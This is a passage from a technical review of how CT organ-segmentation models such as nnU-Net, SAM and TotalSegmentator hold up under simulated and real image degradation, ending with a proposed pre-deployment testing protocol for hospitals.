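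The same subtraction helps resolve a contradiction in the reported effects of augmentation. Highton and colleagues write that nnU-Net's augmentations made the plain network more robust to noise on the liver, but its degradation score rose slightly, from 0.123 to 0.128. For the lungs they report no improvement, although the score fell from 0.050 to 0.046. Both changes are too small to interpret. On noisy liver scans, the augmented network averaged 0.734, compared with 0.685 for the plain network, so augmentation helped there, almost entirely by improving the network in general. The experiment was also a weak test of noise training, because its settings list noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, far below the maximum of 0.316 in nnU-Net's usual recipe.

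### Pretrained models that need a prompt

Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2023 after training it on photographs with more than a billion outlines. Unlike nnU-Net, SAM doesn't label organs by name. The user points out the target with a click or a box, called a prompt, and SAM outlines whatever is there. An image encoder turns the picture into features, a prompt encoder does the same for the prompt, and a mask decoder combines the two into an outline. SAM takes two-dimensional images, so it segments a CT scan one slice at a time.

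Basu (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, tested SAM's segmentation of the spleen on 1,051 slices from 41 abdominal CT scans. The test covered ten conditions: two settings each of blur, noise, reduced resolution, contrast and gamma. For each slice, SAM received the smallest box that enclosed the expert's outline.

| Condition | Mean Dice | Change | Slices below 0.5 |
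|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9145 | – | 0.67% |
| Gamma 0.8 | 0.9134 | −0.0011 | 0.57% |
| Contrast × 1.2 | 0.9139 | −0.0006 | 0.76% |
| Contrast × 0.8 | 0.9150 | +0.0005 | 0.57% |
| Resolution × 0.25 | 0.9151 | +0.0007 | 0.38% |
| Gamma 1.2 | 0.9172 | +0.0027 | 0.57% |
| Noise, SD 10 | 0.9176 | +0.0031 | 0.38% |
| Noise, SD 25 | 0.9183 | +0.0038 | 0.48% |
| Resolution × 0.5 | 0.9202 | +0.0057 | 0.48% |
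| Blur, 3 pixels | 0.9202 | +0.0057 | 0.38% |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 0.9221 | +0.0076 | 0.38% |

The average score rose in eight of the ten conditions, and the largest fall was 0.0011. Basu concludes that SAM is stable under moderate changes in image quality and suggests that the gains come from suppressing fine noise. That could explain the gains from blur and reduced resolution, but not the gain from adding noise.

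The box is a more likely reason for the stability. It comes from the correct segmentation, so it stays accurate however bad the image gets. Suppose a spleen fills 60% of its box. A program that ignored the image and filled the whole box would score 0.75 on that slice, and no corruption could lower its score. SAM scores higher than that, so it clearly uses the image, but the box prevents the worst errors, such as mistaking the liver for the spleen. SAM also can't mark a spleen in a slice that has none, because the test left those slices out.

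Basu chose this design to separate the image encoder's robustness from errors in prompting, and calls the result an upper bound that doesn't support a general claim of clinical readiness. The confidence intervals and significance tests also need some caution, because they treat 1,051 slices from 41 patients as independent. Basu is the study's only author, and an IEEE engineering conference has accepted the manuscript.

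### When the prompt is imprecise

In practice, a person or another program has to supply the prompt. In *On The Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models*, Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer (2026) kept the images clean and damaged the prompts. They tested whether two 3D models, nnInteractive and SAM-Med3D, could turn a rough mask of an organ into a precise one. To make the rough masks, they grew or shrank the correct mask by one to eight voxels, or shifted it by up to three voxels along each axis. The test set was 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 structures.

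Liver outlines barely got worse until the prompt error exceeded about five voxels. Spleen, kidney and gallbladder outlines got worse at much smaller errors, and a mask that was too small reduced accuracy more than one that was too large. nnInteractive was more accurate than SAM-Med3D with precise prompts, but its accuracy fell faster as the prompts got worse. SAM-Med3D may be more stable partly because its preparation step crops the scan around the target organ, which gives it another hint from the correct answer.

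People's prompts vary enough to affect segmentation quality. *BREPS* (2026) tested boxes drawn by real users and found that the quality of the resulting outlines differed by about 15% on average from one user's box to another's. It measured quality by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area, which is stricter than Dice. Bad boxes that a person might still plausibly draw, found by deliberate search, lowered IoU by 30% compared with tight boxes. For bones and muscles in CT, *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026) found that every 2D model tested was sensitive to variation in human prompts. Two 3D models handled variation in one person's prompts, but not all the differences between people.

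These effects are far larger than any change in Basu's table. They may also grow as image quality falls, since a blurred or noisy organ is harder to box accurately, but Basu's design can't show whether they do.

### Two benchmarks without CT results

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, built a larger benchmark with 40 corruptions across eight kinds of medical imaging. Twelve are general, such as noise and blur, and 28 are specific to one kind of imaging, such as metal streaks in CT. To make the five severity levels comparable across corruptions, they adjust each corruption until the image's similarity score (SSIM) falls within a set range, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. This matches levels better than using the same numerical setting for every corruption, though two images with equal SSIM can still be unequally hard to segment.

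The segmentation part of Cui and colleagues' study covers MedSAM, a version of SAM retrained on about 1.5 million medical images paired with outlines, and SAM-Med2D, a similar model. The introduction mentions CT, but the five segmentation tasks involve skin lesions, bowel polyps, brain tumours in MRI, and two structures in the eye.

Cui and colleagues' main finding on segmentation is that corruptions specific to one kind of imaging do disproportionate damage, because they make up nine of the 15 worst. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the segmentation tests used 19 corruptions, and if that is the total, a "top 15" leaves out only four. The average losses don't show a clear pattern either. When they retrained all of MedSAM's weights for each task, specific corruptions lowered IoU by 0.026 on average and general ones by 0.021. For SAM-Med2D, the figures were 0.020 and 0.021.

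Retraining all the weights gave a mean IoU loss of 0.025, compared with 0.048 for LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Full retraining was also more accurate on clean images, so this comparison does not show the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Cui and colleagues describe. RAMP, by contrast, improved one but worsened the other.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RobustMedSAM*, try to make a pretrained model resist degradation by combining parts of two others. The image encoder comes from MedSAM, which has trained on medical images. The mask decoder comes from RobustSAM, a version of SAM trained on 688,000 corrupted photographs. Li and colleagues freeze the encoder and retrain only the decoder, using pairs of clean and corrupted copies of the same image. The training loss is

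$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}(\hat{m}_d, m) + 100\,\mathrm{MSE}(F_d, F_c) + 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(t_d, t_c)$$

where $\hat{m}_d$ is the predicted outline on the corrupted copy and $m$ is the expert's. $F$ and $t$ are two sets of internal values in the decoder, with $d$ for the corrupted copy and $c$ for the clean one, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term rewards a correct outline on the corrupted copy. The other two pull the decoder's internal values for both copies together.

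The training collection covers 35 datasets. Its corruptions for CT are photon (Poisson) noise, stepwise motion, Gaussian noise, blur, and changes in contrast and brightness. However, Li and colleagues report no test result on CT. Their main results come from six datasets of skin, ultrasound, MRI and microscope images:

| Model | Clean, three points | Corrupted, three points | Corrupted, box |
|---|---|---|---|
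| SAM | 0.621 | 0.613 | 0.691 |
| MedSAM | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.801 |
| RobustMedSAM | 0.620 | 0.719 | 0.804 |

On corrupted images, RobustMedSAM beats SAM by 0.106 when prompted with three points inside the correct outline, but it beats MedSAM by only 0.003 when prompted with a box. Corruption hardly changes MedSAM's score, whereas switching the prompt from points to a box raises it by 0.600, because MedSAM was trained only with boxes.

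RobustMedSAM also scores 0.099 higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness didn't reduce accuracy on clean images, since the model matches SAM there. But SAM wasn't trained on these medical tasks, so it is a weak baseline. RobustMedSAM's training loss rewards correct outlines only on corrupted copies, so the model may have specialised in them. If so, it is less accurate on clean images than it could be, which the comparison with SAM wouldn't reveal. A MedSAM decoder trained on the same corruptions would be a fairer comparison, and Li and colleagues name it as future work.

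Nguyen, Mai and Le (2026), in *PGE-SAM*, include abdominal CT in their benchmark, DM-Seg. Like RAMP, it applies two to four general corruptions in random order. Each image is corrupted at three strengths, and a fourth version adds artefacts specific to the imaging type, such as photon starvation and beam hardening in CT. The benchmark also lets a user correct an outline with more clicks. Their model uses the user's clicks and the previous outline to focus on repairing features near the target. In one example from the paper, SAM and MedSAM do not improve with further clicks on a corrupted image.

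### Why the results differ

| Study | Images | Input | Prompt | Corruption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Abdominal CT, 185 patients | 3D | None | 13 types, applied to the image | nnU-Net loses 0.264 Dice |
| Highton and colleagues | Liver CT, 30 patients | 3D | None | Noise, metal, motion in a simulated scanner | 0.061 to 0.217 weighted Dice loss under noise |
| Basu | Spleen CT, 41 patients | 2D | Box from the correct outline | Five mild to moderate types, applied to the image | −0.001 to +0.008 Dice |
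| Cui and colleagues | Skin, bowel, brain, eye | 2D | Not stated | 19 types, levels matched by SSIM | 0.025 to 0.048 IoU loss |
| Li and colleagues | Skin, ultrasound, MRI, microscopy | 2D | Points or box from the correct outline | 12 types, applied to the image | SAM loses 0.008 Dice with points |

Prompts probably explain the largest differences. A prompted model in these tests only has to trace the organ's edge, but nnU-Net also has to find the organ, and corruption can make it fail at either task.

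The difference between 2D and 3D input strengthens this effect. In Basu's test, SAM received about 26 correct boxes per patient, which show where the spleen begins and ends and roughly how wide it is at every level. A 3D network without prompts has to infer this from the scan. It can use neighbouring slices to compensate for noise, but it is also exposed to damage between slices, such as a step caused by patient motion, which doesn't appear in a 2D model's input.

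Dice scores averaged over slices aren't comparable with those averaged over whole organs. Suppose an organ covers 10,000 pixels in one slice and 100 in another, and a model predicts the correct number of pixels in each but scores 0.95 on the first and 0.30 on the second. The slice average is 0.63, but the Dice score for the whole volume is 0.94.

Severity explains some of the disagreement, but less than the word "moderate" suggests. Basu's contrast and gamma changes are milder than those nnU-Net trains on by default, and no image received two corruptions at once. But SAM's input runs from 0 to 255 over a 400 HU window, so if Basu added the noise after windowing, a standard deviation of 25 is about 39 HU. That is several times the noise of a routine scan, and close to the second of Kang and colleagues' five noise levels if those levels are standard deviations. SAM's score still didn't fall,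 which again suggests that the box prompt helped keep it stable.

The tests also differ in realism. Only Highton and colleagues simulated the scanning process, so their noise has a grain like that of real CT. Theirs are also the only results in the table for metal in CT, and the metal lowered every network's score on both tasks. Basu's test included no streaks, so SAM's stability there doesn't show how it would perform on a patient with a hip replacement.

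None of these studies ran SAM and nnU-Net on the same corrupted CT scans. A fair comparison would also need boxes drawn by people who had seen only the corrupted copy.

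## Do simulated corruptions predict performance on real degraded scans?

Nearly every robustness score so far comes from good scans that researchers degraded with software. Scans that were poor from the start can have different noise texture, streaks and HU values, so a model might do well on one kind and poorly on the other. The most useful comparisons between the two concern radiation dose, where simulated noise can be fairly realistic, and cone-beam CT, where one group tested the same models on simulated and real scans.

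### Chest scans at a fraction of the dose

In their chest CT study at Stanford, Li and colleagues wanted to find out whether a scan taken for one purpose, such as lung cancer screening, could also reveal other diseases, including fatty liver and osteoporosis. They used their noise-scaling method to simulate copies of 50 scans at doses from 1% to 75% of the original. They then ran every copy through TotalSegmentator, a public tool that uses nnU-Net to outline 117 structures and was trained on the dataset of the same name.

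The Dice scores compare each low-dose outline with TotalSegmentator's outline at full dose, so they measure consistency rather than accuracy. The scores fell for every organ as the dose fell. At very low doses, the liver and lung outlines still agreed closely with the full-dose ones, but those of the first lumbar vertebra, a much smaller structure, agreed less well. For some patients, the software found no usable vertebra.

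Li and colleagues also checked whether the measurements taken inside the outlines would still classify patients correctly. A low-dose measurement can be wrong because the outline has moved or because the HU values have shifted. To separate the two, they swapped images and outlines between doses:

| Image | Outline | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose | Low dose | Outline and HU |
| Low dose | Full dose | HU only |
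| Full dose | Low dose | Outline only |
| Low dose, HU corrected | Low dose | Outline, plus any HU error the correction misses |

The correction removes the difference between an organ's average HU over all patients at the low dose and the same average at full dose. Accuracy in the next table means agreement with the full-dose classification. A missing measurement counts as an error.

| Condition | Measurement | Dose | Accuracy | After HU correction |
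|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty liver | Average HU of the liver | 3% | 88% | 96% |
| Muscle loss | Average HU of the back muscles | 3% | 84% | 90% |
| Enlarged heart | Heart volume | 3% | 94% | – |
| Osteoporosis | Average HU inside the vertebra | 25% | 98% | Little benefit |
| Emphysema | Share of lung below −950 HU | 25% | 58% | 92% |
| Calcium in heart arteries | Score from a separate model | 25% | 96% | – |

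In the most instructive case, emphysema, only 29 of the 50 patients kept their full-dose classification at 25% dose, although the lung outlines were good. Accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues applied the low-dose outlines to the full-dose images. Dice scores alone would have missed these classification errors because they measure only how well the outlines overlap.

Most of the errors were false alarms. Noise alone can cause them, because emphysema is measured by counting voxels below a fixed threshold. If healthy lung averages −880 HU and the noise has a standard deviation of 30 HU, about 1% of voxels fall below a threshold of −950 HU. Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise, which raises the share to 12%. But random noise doesn't change the average HU, so a correction based on the average could not fix it. Since the correction raised accuracy to 92%, the average must have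 shifted too.

That 92% is probably optimistic. Li and colleagues tested the correction on the same 50 patients they used to calculate it, and the calculation needed full-dose scans, which a low-dose screening programme wouldn't have. The 95% intervals are also wide, at 43–72% before correction and 81–98% after.

For the vertebra, by contrast, the outline caused the failure. Below 25% dose, accuracy dropped sharply. Correcting the HU values barely helped, but using the full-dose outline on the low-dose image kept accuracy fairly high. The measurement excludes the outer 3 mm of the vertebra to avoid its dense shell, so a thin or patchy outline may leave nothing to measure.

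### Patients scanned twice

The 50 low-dose sets are simulations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that real low-dose scans may have different texture and artefacts. They therefore added 22 people who had two real chest scans in one session on a photon-counting scanner, which registers X-ray photons one by one. The first scan used a normal lung screening dose, averaging 2.65 mGy. The second used about a tenth of that, 0.27 mGy, which is close to the dose of a chest X-ray and about 4% of the 6.4 mGy average for the full-dose scans in the simulated part.

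Measurements from the two scans correlated strongly, with $R^2$ above 0.89 for everything except coronary calcium. This is encouraging, but $R^2$ ignores constant offsets. If every liver read 10 HU too low on the second scan, the offset wouldn't lower $R^2$, but patients near the cut-off would be misclassified. Li and colleagues found consistent offsets between the two doses. Dose may not be the only cause, because the second scan also used a lower tube voltage and a tin filter, both of which can change HU values.

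They report neither Dice scores nor classification accuracy for these 22 people. The real scans support the general finding that measurements remain usable at very low dose, but they can't be used to check the simulated Dice scores or the 58% for emphysema. The comparison is also between two doses on one scanner, so it gives little evidence of how well a model trained on conventional CT works on photon-counting images.

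### Other tests at reduced dose

Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tsanda and colleagues in which TotalSegmentator remained highly accurate at 20% of the standard dose, again in simulation. Yang, Ko and Yang tested the same tool at the same dose level in *Evaluating auto‐contouring accuracy in reduced CT dose images for radiopharmaceutical therapies*. Their patients received a radioactive drug, and doctors need organ outlines to calculate how much radiation each organ absorbs. At 20% dose, the accuracy of that calculation fell by no more than 4%, and it fell further at lower doses.

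Small structures again suffer earlier. *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes* gives results for 61 scans:

| Dose | Dice without augmentation | Dice with augmentation | HD95 without (mm) | HD95 with (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

Without augmentation, the drop in performance at 25% dose came almost entirely from nodes under 8 mm across, while the score for larger nodes stayed at 0.79. Augmentation halved the drop and, unlike RAMP's augmentation, did not reduce performance at full dose.

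*Low dose threshold for measuring cardiac functional metrics using four‐dimensional CT* identifies a point at which an ordinary network begins to fail on scans of the beating heart. In an example patient, outlines at a tube current of 50 mA still had a Dice score of at least 0.932 against those at standard dose. Radiation dose is proportional to current, so 50 mA was about 12% of the average standard dose. Below 50 mA, the ordinary network clearly got worse, while one trained with synthesised low-dose images performed much better at 25 mA and even 10 mA.

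According to *Deep learning-based segmentation of ultra-low-dose CT images*, recent models cope well with different scanners, reconstruction methods and contrast agents, but outlining organs in low-dose scans remains difficult. The paper studies the ultra-low-dose scans that accompany nuclear medicine imaging, which suffer from beam hardening and photon starvation as well as noise. Scaling up the noise in a better scan reproduces few of those artefacts, so the simulated studies may overestimate how well models perform at the lowest doses.

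### Why the two kinds of test disagree

TotalSegmentator's segmentation of large organs stayed stable at 3% dose, but Kang and colleagues' nnU-Net dropped to a Dice score of 0.001 in its worst setting. Both models use nnU-Net, so network design can't explain the difference.

The type of corruption probably explains much of it. The conventional networks in Kang and colleagues' comparison did worst on salt-and-pepper noise, which a lower dose doesn't produce, and on the compound corruption.

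The best conventional network averaged 0.610 on Gaussian noise. If a full-dose scan has 10 HU of noise, a 3% dose gives about 58 HU. That is close to the middle of Kang and colleagues' five noise levels if their intensity scale is 400 HU wide, and similar noise would then have lowered performance far more in their test. If the scale is much wider, their noise was stronger than a 3% dose would produce, and the drop is less surprising.

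The texture of the noise may also matter. Ordinary CT scans already contain correlated noise, so training on them exposes a network to a weak version of low-dose noise, but not to noise that is independent in every voxel. The Dice scores also aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues measure consistency rather than accuracy. Running Kang and colleagues' networks on the 50 dose-reduced scans would show which explanation is right. Until then, the 0.143 gain Kang and colleagues report for RAMP shouldn't be read as a gain for low-dose patients.

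### Simulated and real cone-beam scans

Cone-beam scans, taken on the radiotherapy table, have more scatter and noise than diagnostic CT and often cut off part of the body. In *IMPACT-SEG*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline 126 structures in CT, cone-beam CT and MRI. They compared it with three public multi-organ models on 497 simulated and 139 real cone-beam scans. The simulation imitates five scanner set-ups and includes scatter, breathing motion, metal and truncation, so it is much more detailed than anything in RAMP.

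| Model | Dice, simulated | Dice, real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator | 0.741 | 0.454 | −0.287 |
| CADS | 0.740 | 0.489 | −0.251 |
| NV-Segment-CTMR | 0.710 | 0.671 | −0.039 |
| IMPACT-Seg 3D | 0.855 | 0.842 | −0.013 |

IMPACT-Seg ranked first on both the simulated corruptions and the real scans, but the other three models ranked in the opposite order. A hospital choosing among those three by their simulated scores would have picked TotalSegmentator, which did worst of the three on the real scans.

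Several factors confound the comparison. The simulated and real scans come from different patients, and the simulated ones derive from a collection used to train TotalSegmentator and CADS, which inflates both models' scores on them. The reference outlines for the real scans came from an aligned CT of the same patient, so any misalignment lowers the scores on those scans. But misalignment affects all four models, so it can't account for a gap of more than 0.2 between NV-Segment-CTMR and TotalSegmentator.

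On a second set of real scans, unlike the first, TotalSegmentator outperformed NV-Segment-CTMR, as it had in the simulation. This set has 80 cone-beam scans from 40 patients with pancreatic cancer, and experts outlined the stomach and bowel directly on each scan. TotalSegmentator scored 0.634 and NV-Segment-CTMR 0.536, although they had been nearly equal on the same patients' planning CTs (0.828 and 0.817). IMPACT-Seg 3D scored 0.735 on the cone-beam scans. So results on one set of real scans don't reliably predict results on another either, at least when the organs and the hospital both change.

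Hémon and colleagues also measured what simulated scans contribute to training. They trained a smaller version of their network on three sets of increasing size:

| Training scans | Dice, simulated cone-beam | Dice, real cone-beam |
|---|---|---|
| 624 CT | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| The same, plus 139 real cone-beam | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| The same, plus 485 simulated cone-beam | 0.830 | 0.810 |

Each kind of training scan mainly improved performance on test scans of the same kind. Adding the 139 real scans raised the score by 0.023 on real scans and 0.006 on simulated ones, while adding the 485 simulations raised it by 0.012 on real scans and 0.074 on simulated ones. The simulations were added after the real scans, when there was less room for improvement. They also increased the share of cone-beam images in training from 10% to 45%, so some of their benefit may come simply from more exposure to such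 images. They did not reduce performance on ordinary CT.

If RAMP's gain of 0.143 also shrank to a sixth, it would be about 0.02 on real degraded scans, less than half of what RAMP loses on clean ones. We have no particular reason to expect the same ratio for a different method and kind of scan, but it is the only such figure available here, and it came from a far more realistic simulation than Kang and colleagues'.

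The network trained on CT alone beat all three public models on the real cone-beam scans. Hémon and colleagues don't explain why, but the way intensities are rescaled may be the reason. IMPACT-Seg rescales every scan by its own mean and standard deviation, whereas nnU-Net's fixed rescaling for CT doesn't remove a general shift in HU. TotalSegmentator and CADS are the two models built on nnU-Net, and their performance also fell the most. If rescaling is the cause, changing the preprocessing could improve performance on real scans more than training on many simulated corruptions.

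### Do realistic training images work better?

The evidence on CT noise is limited. A 2019 experiment by Omigbodun and colleagues found no advantage for physics-based noise, but Highton and colleagues point out that it covered only one task. That task, deciding whether a small patch of lung contains a nodule, doesn't require finding an exact boundary.

In a more telling experiment, from microscopy, Yapp, Novikov and colleagues (2022, *UnMICST*) trained three kinds of network to outline cell nuclei in tissue. Such images are often out of focus, and the usual remedy is to add Gaussian blur to the training images. The team instead photographed the tissue again with the focus 3 µm too high and 3 µm too low, and once more with an exposure so long that 70–80% of pixels were saturated. The tissue hadn't moved, so the experts' outlines fitted every version.

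Networks trained with Gaussian blur did well on test images with Gaussian blur. On images that were actually defocused or saturated, they were only slightly better than networks trained without it. Adding real defocused and saturated images to the training set raised the share of nuclei outlined with an IoU of at least 0.6 by 40–60%. Replacing the defocused images with an equal number of rotated ones gave much poorer results on defocused test images, so the gain wasn't due to more data.

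This is a warning about any test that, like RAMP's, uses the same software to damage both the training and the test images. It doesn't prove that real images are better in general, because Yapp and colleagues prepared their test images in the same way as their training images. The real augmentation therefore had the advantage of matching the test, just as Gaussian blur did on blurred images. Gaussian blur also can't imitate saturation.

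Training on simulated damage can improve performance on real degraded scans when the simulation resembles the real damage. Highton and colleagues cite Shaw and colleagues (2020), who made a segmentation network more robust to real motion artefacts by adding simulated motion to its MRI training images. In CT, the random windowing of Østmo and colleagues and FBPAug's simulated kernels also helped on real scans. Each of these three methods closely imitates one specific fault, whereas RAMP imitates many faults roughly.

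Yapp and colleagues' method is harder to copy in CT because nobody should irradiate patients a second time just to obtain training data. But a scanner can reconstruct the same measurements with several kernels and slice thicknesses at no extra dose. This would supply real examples of two common degradations, and the same outline would apply to every reconstruction.

### What photographs and street scenes suggest

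Researchers asked the same question earlier about photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared classifiers on synthetic changes, such as added noise, and on natural ones, where the new photographs came from a different source. Robustness to synthetic changes was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to natural ones. Training on more diverse data was the only measure that helped with several natural changes.

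Photographs from a new source may still be sharp, so for CT that result applies more to scans from a new hospital than to noisy scans. It fits RAMP's last place on the unaltered AbdomenCT-1K scans, which came from different hospitals but may not have differed in image quality.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion, and their test is closer to the CT problem. It involves segmentation, and the real images are degraded. They took networks trained on ordinary street scenes and scored them on 15 synthetic corruptions at medium strength, then on real scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog. Across networks, the average synthetic score and the real score had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect match. For single conditions, the match varied widely:

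| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues call synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy for comparing models, which is fair for average performance but not for individual conditions. Based on the squared correlations, performance in synthetic snow explains about 75% of the variation between networks in real snow, while performance in synthetic fog explains only 12% in real fog. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it predicts.

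Even the overall correlation may be due in large part to general quality, because better networks tend to score higher on everything. Agnihotri and colleagues don't separate this from robustness. The correlation also describes how the networks rank, not how much each one's performance drops. Those networks had trained on street scenes rather than on the test corruptions, whereas RAMP trains on all 13 of its test families. This can raise RAMP's score on synthetic corruptions without raising its score on real degraded scans, so the correlation might not hold for it.

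### A direct test of RAMP

Kang and colleagues list the lack of real low-quality scans as the first limitation of their study. Filling the gap would take three sets of images from the same patients: good scans, real degraded scans, and simulated copies of the good scans with matching damage. Each would go through the same trained networks, at least RAMP and a standard nnU-Net, and preferably also one trained with a single corruption per image. The result could then be expressed as

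$$R = \frac{D_{\text{real}}^{\text{RAMP}} - D_{\text{real}}^{\text{nnU-Net}}}{D_{\text{sim}}^{\text{RAMP}} - D_{\text{sim}}^{\text{nnU-Net}}}$$

where $D$ is the average Dice score on the real degraded scans or on the simulated copies. If RAMP leads on the simulated copies, an $R$ of 1 means that the simulation predicted the real gain, and 0 means that the gain exists only in simulation. A negative value means that RAMP does worse than nnU-Net on real scans.

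How to obtain the real scans depends on the fault:

| Degradation | Source of real scans | Reference outline |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, slice thickness | One set of measurements, reconstructed twice | The same for both |
| Low dose | Two scans in one session | Checked on each scan, since breathing moves organs |
| Motion | Scans that staff repeated because the patient moved | Drawn separately on each scan |
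| Metal | Patients with implants | Drawn on the degraded scan by two experts |

A scan with metal artifacts has no matching artifact-free scan, because the implant can't be removed to take a clean one. Disagreement between experts limits how well any model can be shown to perform. On ten of the pancreatic cone-beam scans, two observers' segmentations agreed with a Dice score of only 0.847.

The test needn't be large. If the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of 0.10 across patients, 22 patients give a 95% interval of about ±0.044, and 45 give about ±0.03. Either sample would be enough to confirm or refute a gain of 0.143, but not one of 0.02.

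Kang and colleagues could start testing this without collecting new scans. The 139 real cone-beam scans are from a public collection, and Hémon and colleagues have released outlines of organs in them, including the liver, spleen and kidneys. The pancreatic scans wouldn't work because experts outlined only the stomach and small bowel, which RAMP's networks don't segment.

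## What should testing before deployment require?

A hospital choosing a segmentation product needs to know how often the product will fail on the hospital's scans and whether staff will notice the failures. An average Dice score on good scans measures neither. A useful test includes the kinds of poor scans the hospital expects, has a limit on failures set beforehand, and covers enough patients to show that the product stays within that limit.

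### Why ordinary test scores can mislead

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of networks with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. Within a group, scores were nearly identical on ordinary test images but varied more under stress tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A buyer who sees only a network's ordinary score therefore can't tell how well it would do under stress tests.

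Some stress tests score groups of cases separately or use data from a new source. Others change one property of an image and record how the output changes, as corruption tests do. Eche, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) brought stress testing to radiology in *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, and recommended it to check whether a model will generalise.

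Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on their skin cancer classifiers in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models*. The classifiers matched dermatologists on curated photographs, but simple changes such as rotating the picture produced wrong answers for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset. Those rates don't carry over to CT outlines, but a CT model that does well on curated scans could also fail on altered ones.

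### A test protocol

No published protocol covers all the testing a CT segmentation product needs, so the table combines steps from different studies with steps inferred from their evidence. The last column gives the study that used or recommended each step, or "inferred" if none of them prescribed it.

| Step | What to fix or report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Organs, measurement, patients, who checks the outlines | Kang and colleagues recommend documenting use and setting; details inferred |
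| Expected degradations | Which faults occur locally, and how often | Highton and colleagues for noise; other faults inferred |
| Severity | Noise in HU, implant size in mm, movement in degrees, share of usual dose | Highton and colleagues; dose inferred |
| Combinations | Faults that occur together, at similar severity | Taifour and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar faults | At least one corruption family absent from training | Kang and colleagues |
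| Real scans | Poor scans from the hospital's own archive | Kang and colleagues name this as a gap in their study |
| Results | Each organ separately, and the error in the clinical measurement | Kang and colleagues for organs; they leave measurements to future work |
| Failure limit | What counts as a failure, and the highest acceptable rate | Inferred |
| Test data | Kept out of training and tuning | Kang and colleagues |

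Suppose a surgical unit wants liver volumes. Staff measure the noise in 200 recent abdominal scans and find a median of 12 HU, with 5% of scans above 25 HU. They might then test at 12, 25 and 40 HU, where the last level allows for a future low-dose protocol. Independent noise adds in squares, so raising a 12 HU scan to 25 HU takes

$$\sqrt{25^2 - 12^2} \approx 22\ \text{HU}$$

of added noise. If noise variance is inversely proportional to dose, the result is equivalent to about 23% of the original dose. A radiographer can check that figure against the protocols in use, which nobody can do with a "severity level 3".

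The number of fault combinations grows quickly, but testing them remains practical. Four faults at three levels give 12 single-fault settings. Pairing the faults only at matching levels, which is close to what Taifour and colleagues do, adds 18 more. Applying all 30 settings to one scan from each of 30 patients produces 900 altered scans, which take 15 hours of computing at one minute each.

Good figures on how often faults occur are hard to find. Highton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dasegowda and colleagues in which radiologists saw motion artefacts severe enough to affect interpretation in 30% of outpatient CT scans of the lung arteries. Breathing and heartbeat matter less in the pelvis, so a hospital should count how often faults occur in its own scans.

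Choosing a fault that a commercial model wasn't trained on is difficult, because manufacturers rarely publish their augmentation recipes. A hospital can ask for the recipe. If it can't get it, metal streaks and missing projections are better choices than noise or blur, which nearly every training recipe contains.

The definition of failure matters as much as the permitted failure rate. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, count a brain tumour outline as failed if its Dice score is below 0.65, but they write that radiotherapy planning generally needs at least 0.75 to 0.86. An outline scoring 0.70 would therefore pass their test and still be unfit for the use they have in mind. For the surgical unit above, a volume error of more than 10% would be a better definition than any Dice score, provided that surgeons agree on the 10% before they see the results.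 Otherwise, they could easily choose a limit that the product already meets.

### How can a hospital test a closed product?

The test that Highton and colleagues designed for closed products, whose inner workings the buyer can't see, has five steps.

1. The hospital collects a few of its own scans, and an expert outlines the target on each.
2. Software estimates the scan's noise and the scanner's geometry from the image alone, since the file often doesn't record them.
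3. A simulated scanner produces copies with more noise, a metal implant or a sudden movement.
4. The product segments the originals and all the copies.
5. Software compares every result with the expert's outline, then combines the scores into one figure for each fault.

A hospital can also compare competing products on the same scans, and test for faults that its small collection doesn't yet contain. Highton and colleagues stress testing for these faults because scanners deteriorate and protocols change during a product's life.

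The geometry step takes the beam angle $\phi$ as 60° and the width of the circular field of view $d_{\text{fov}}$ from the image. The distance from the X-ray source to the centre is then

$$d_1 = \frac{d_{\text{fov}}}{\sin(\phi/2)}$$

Anyone rebuilding the method should treat $d_{\text{fov}}$ as the radius. The paper calls it the diameter, but using the diameter would put the source twice as far away as the geometry requires.

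The simulation gets the noise wrong on scans that cut off part of the body. It treats everything outside the image as air, so its X-rays pass through too little tissue at some angles. Large patients are the most likely to extend beyond the image, and they also tend to have the noisiest scans. Highton and colleagues suggest filling in the missing anatomy from a complete reference scan.

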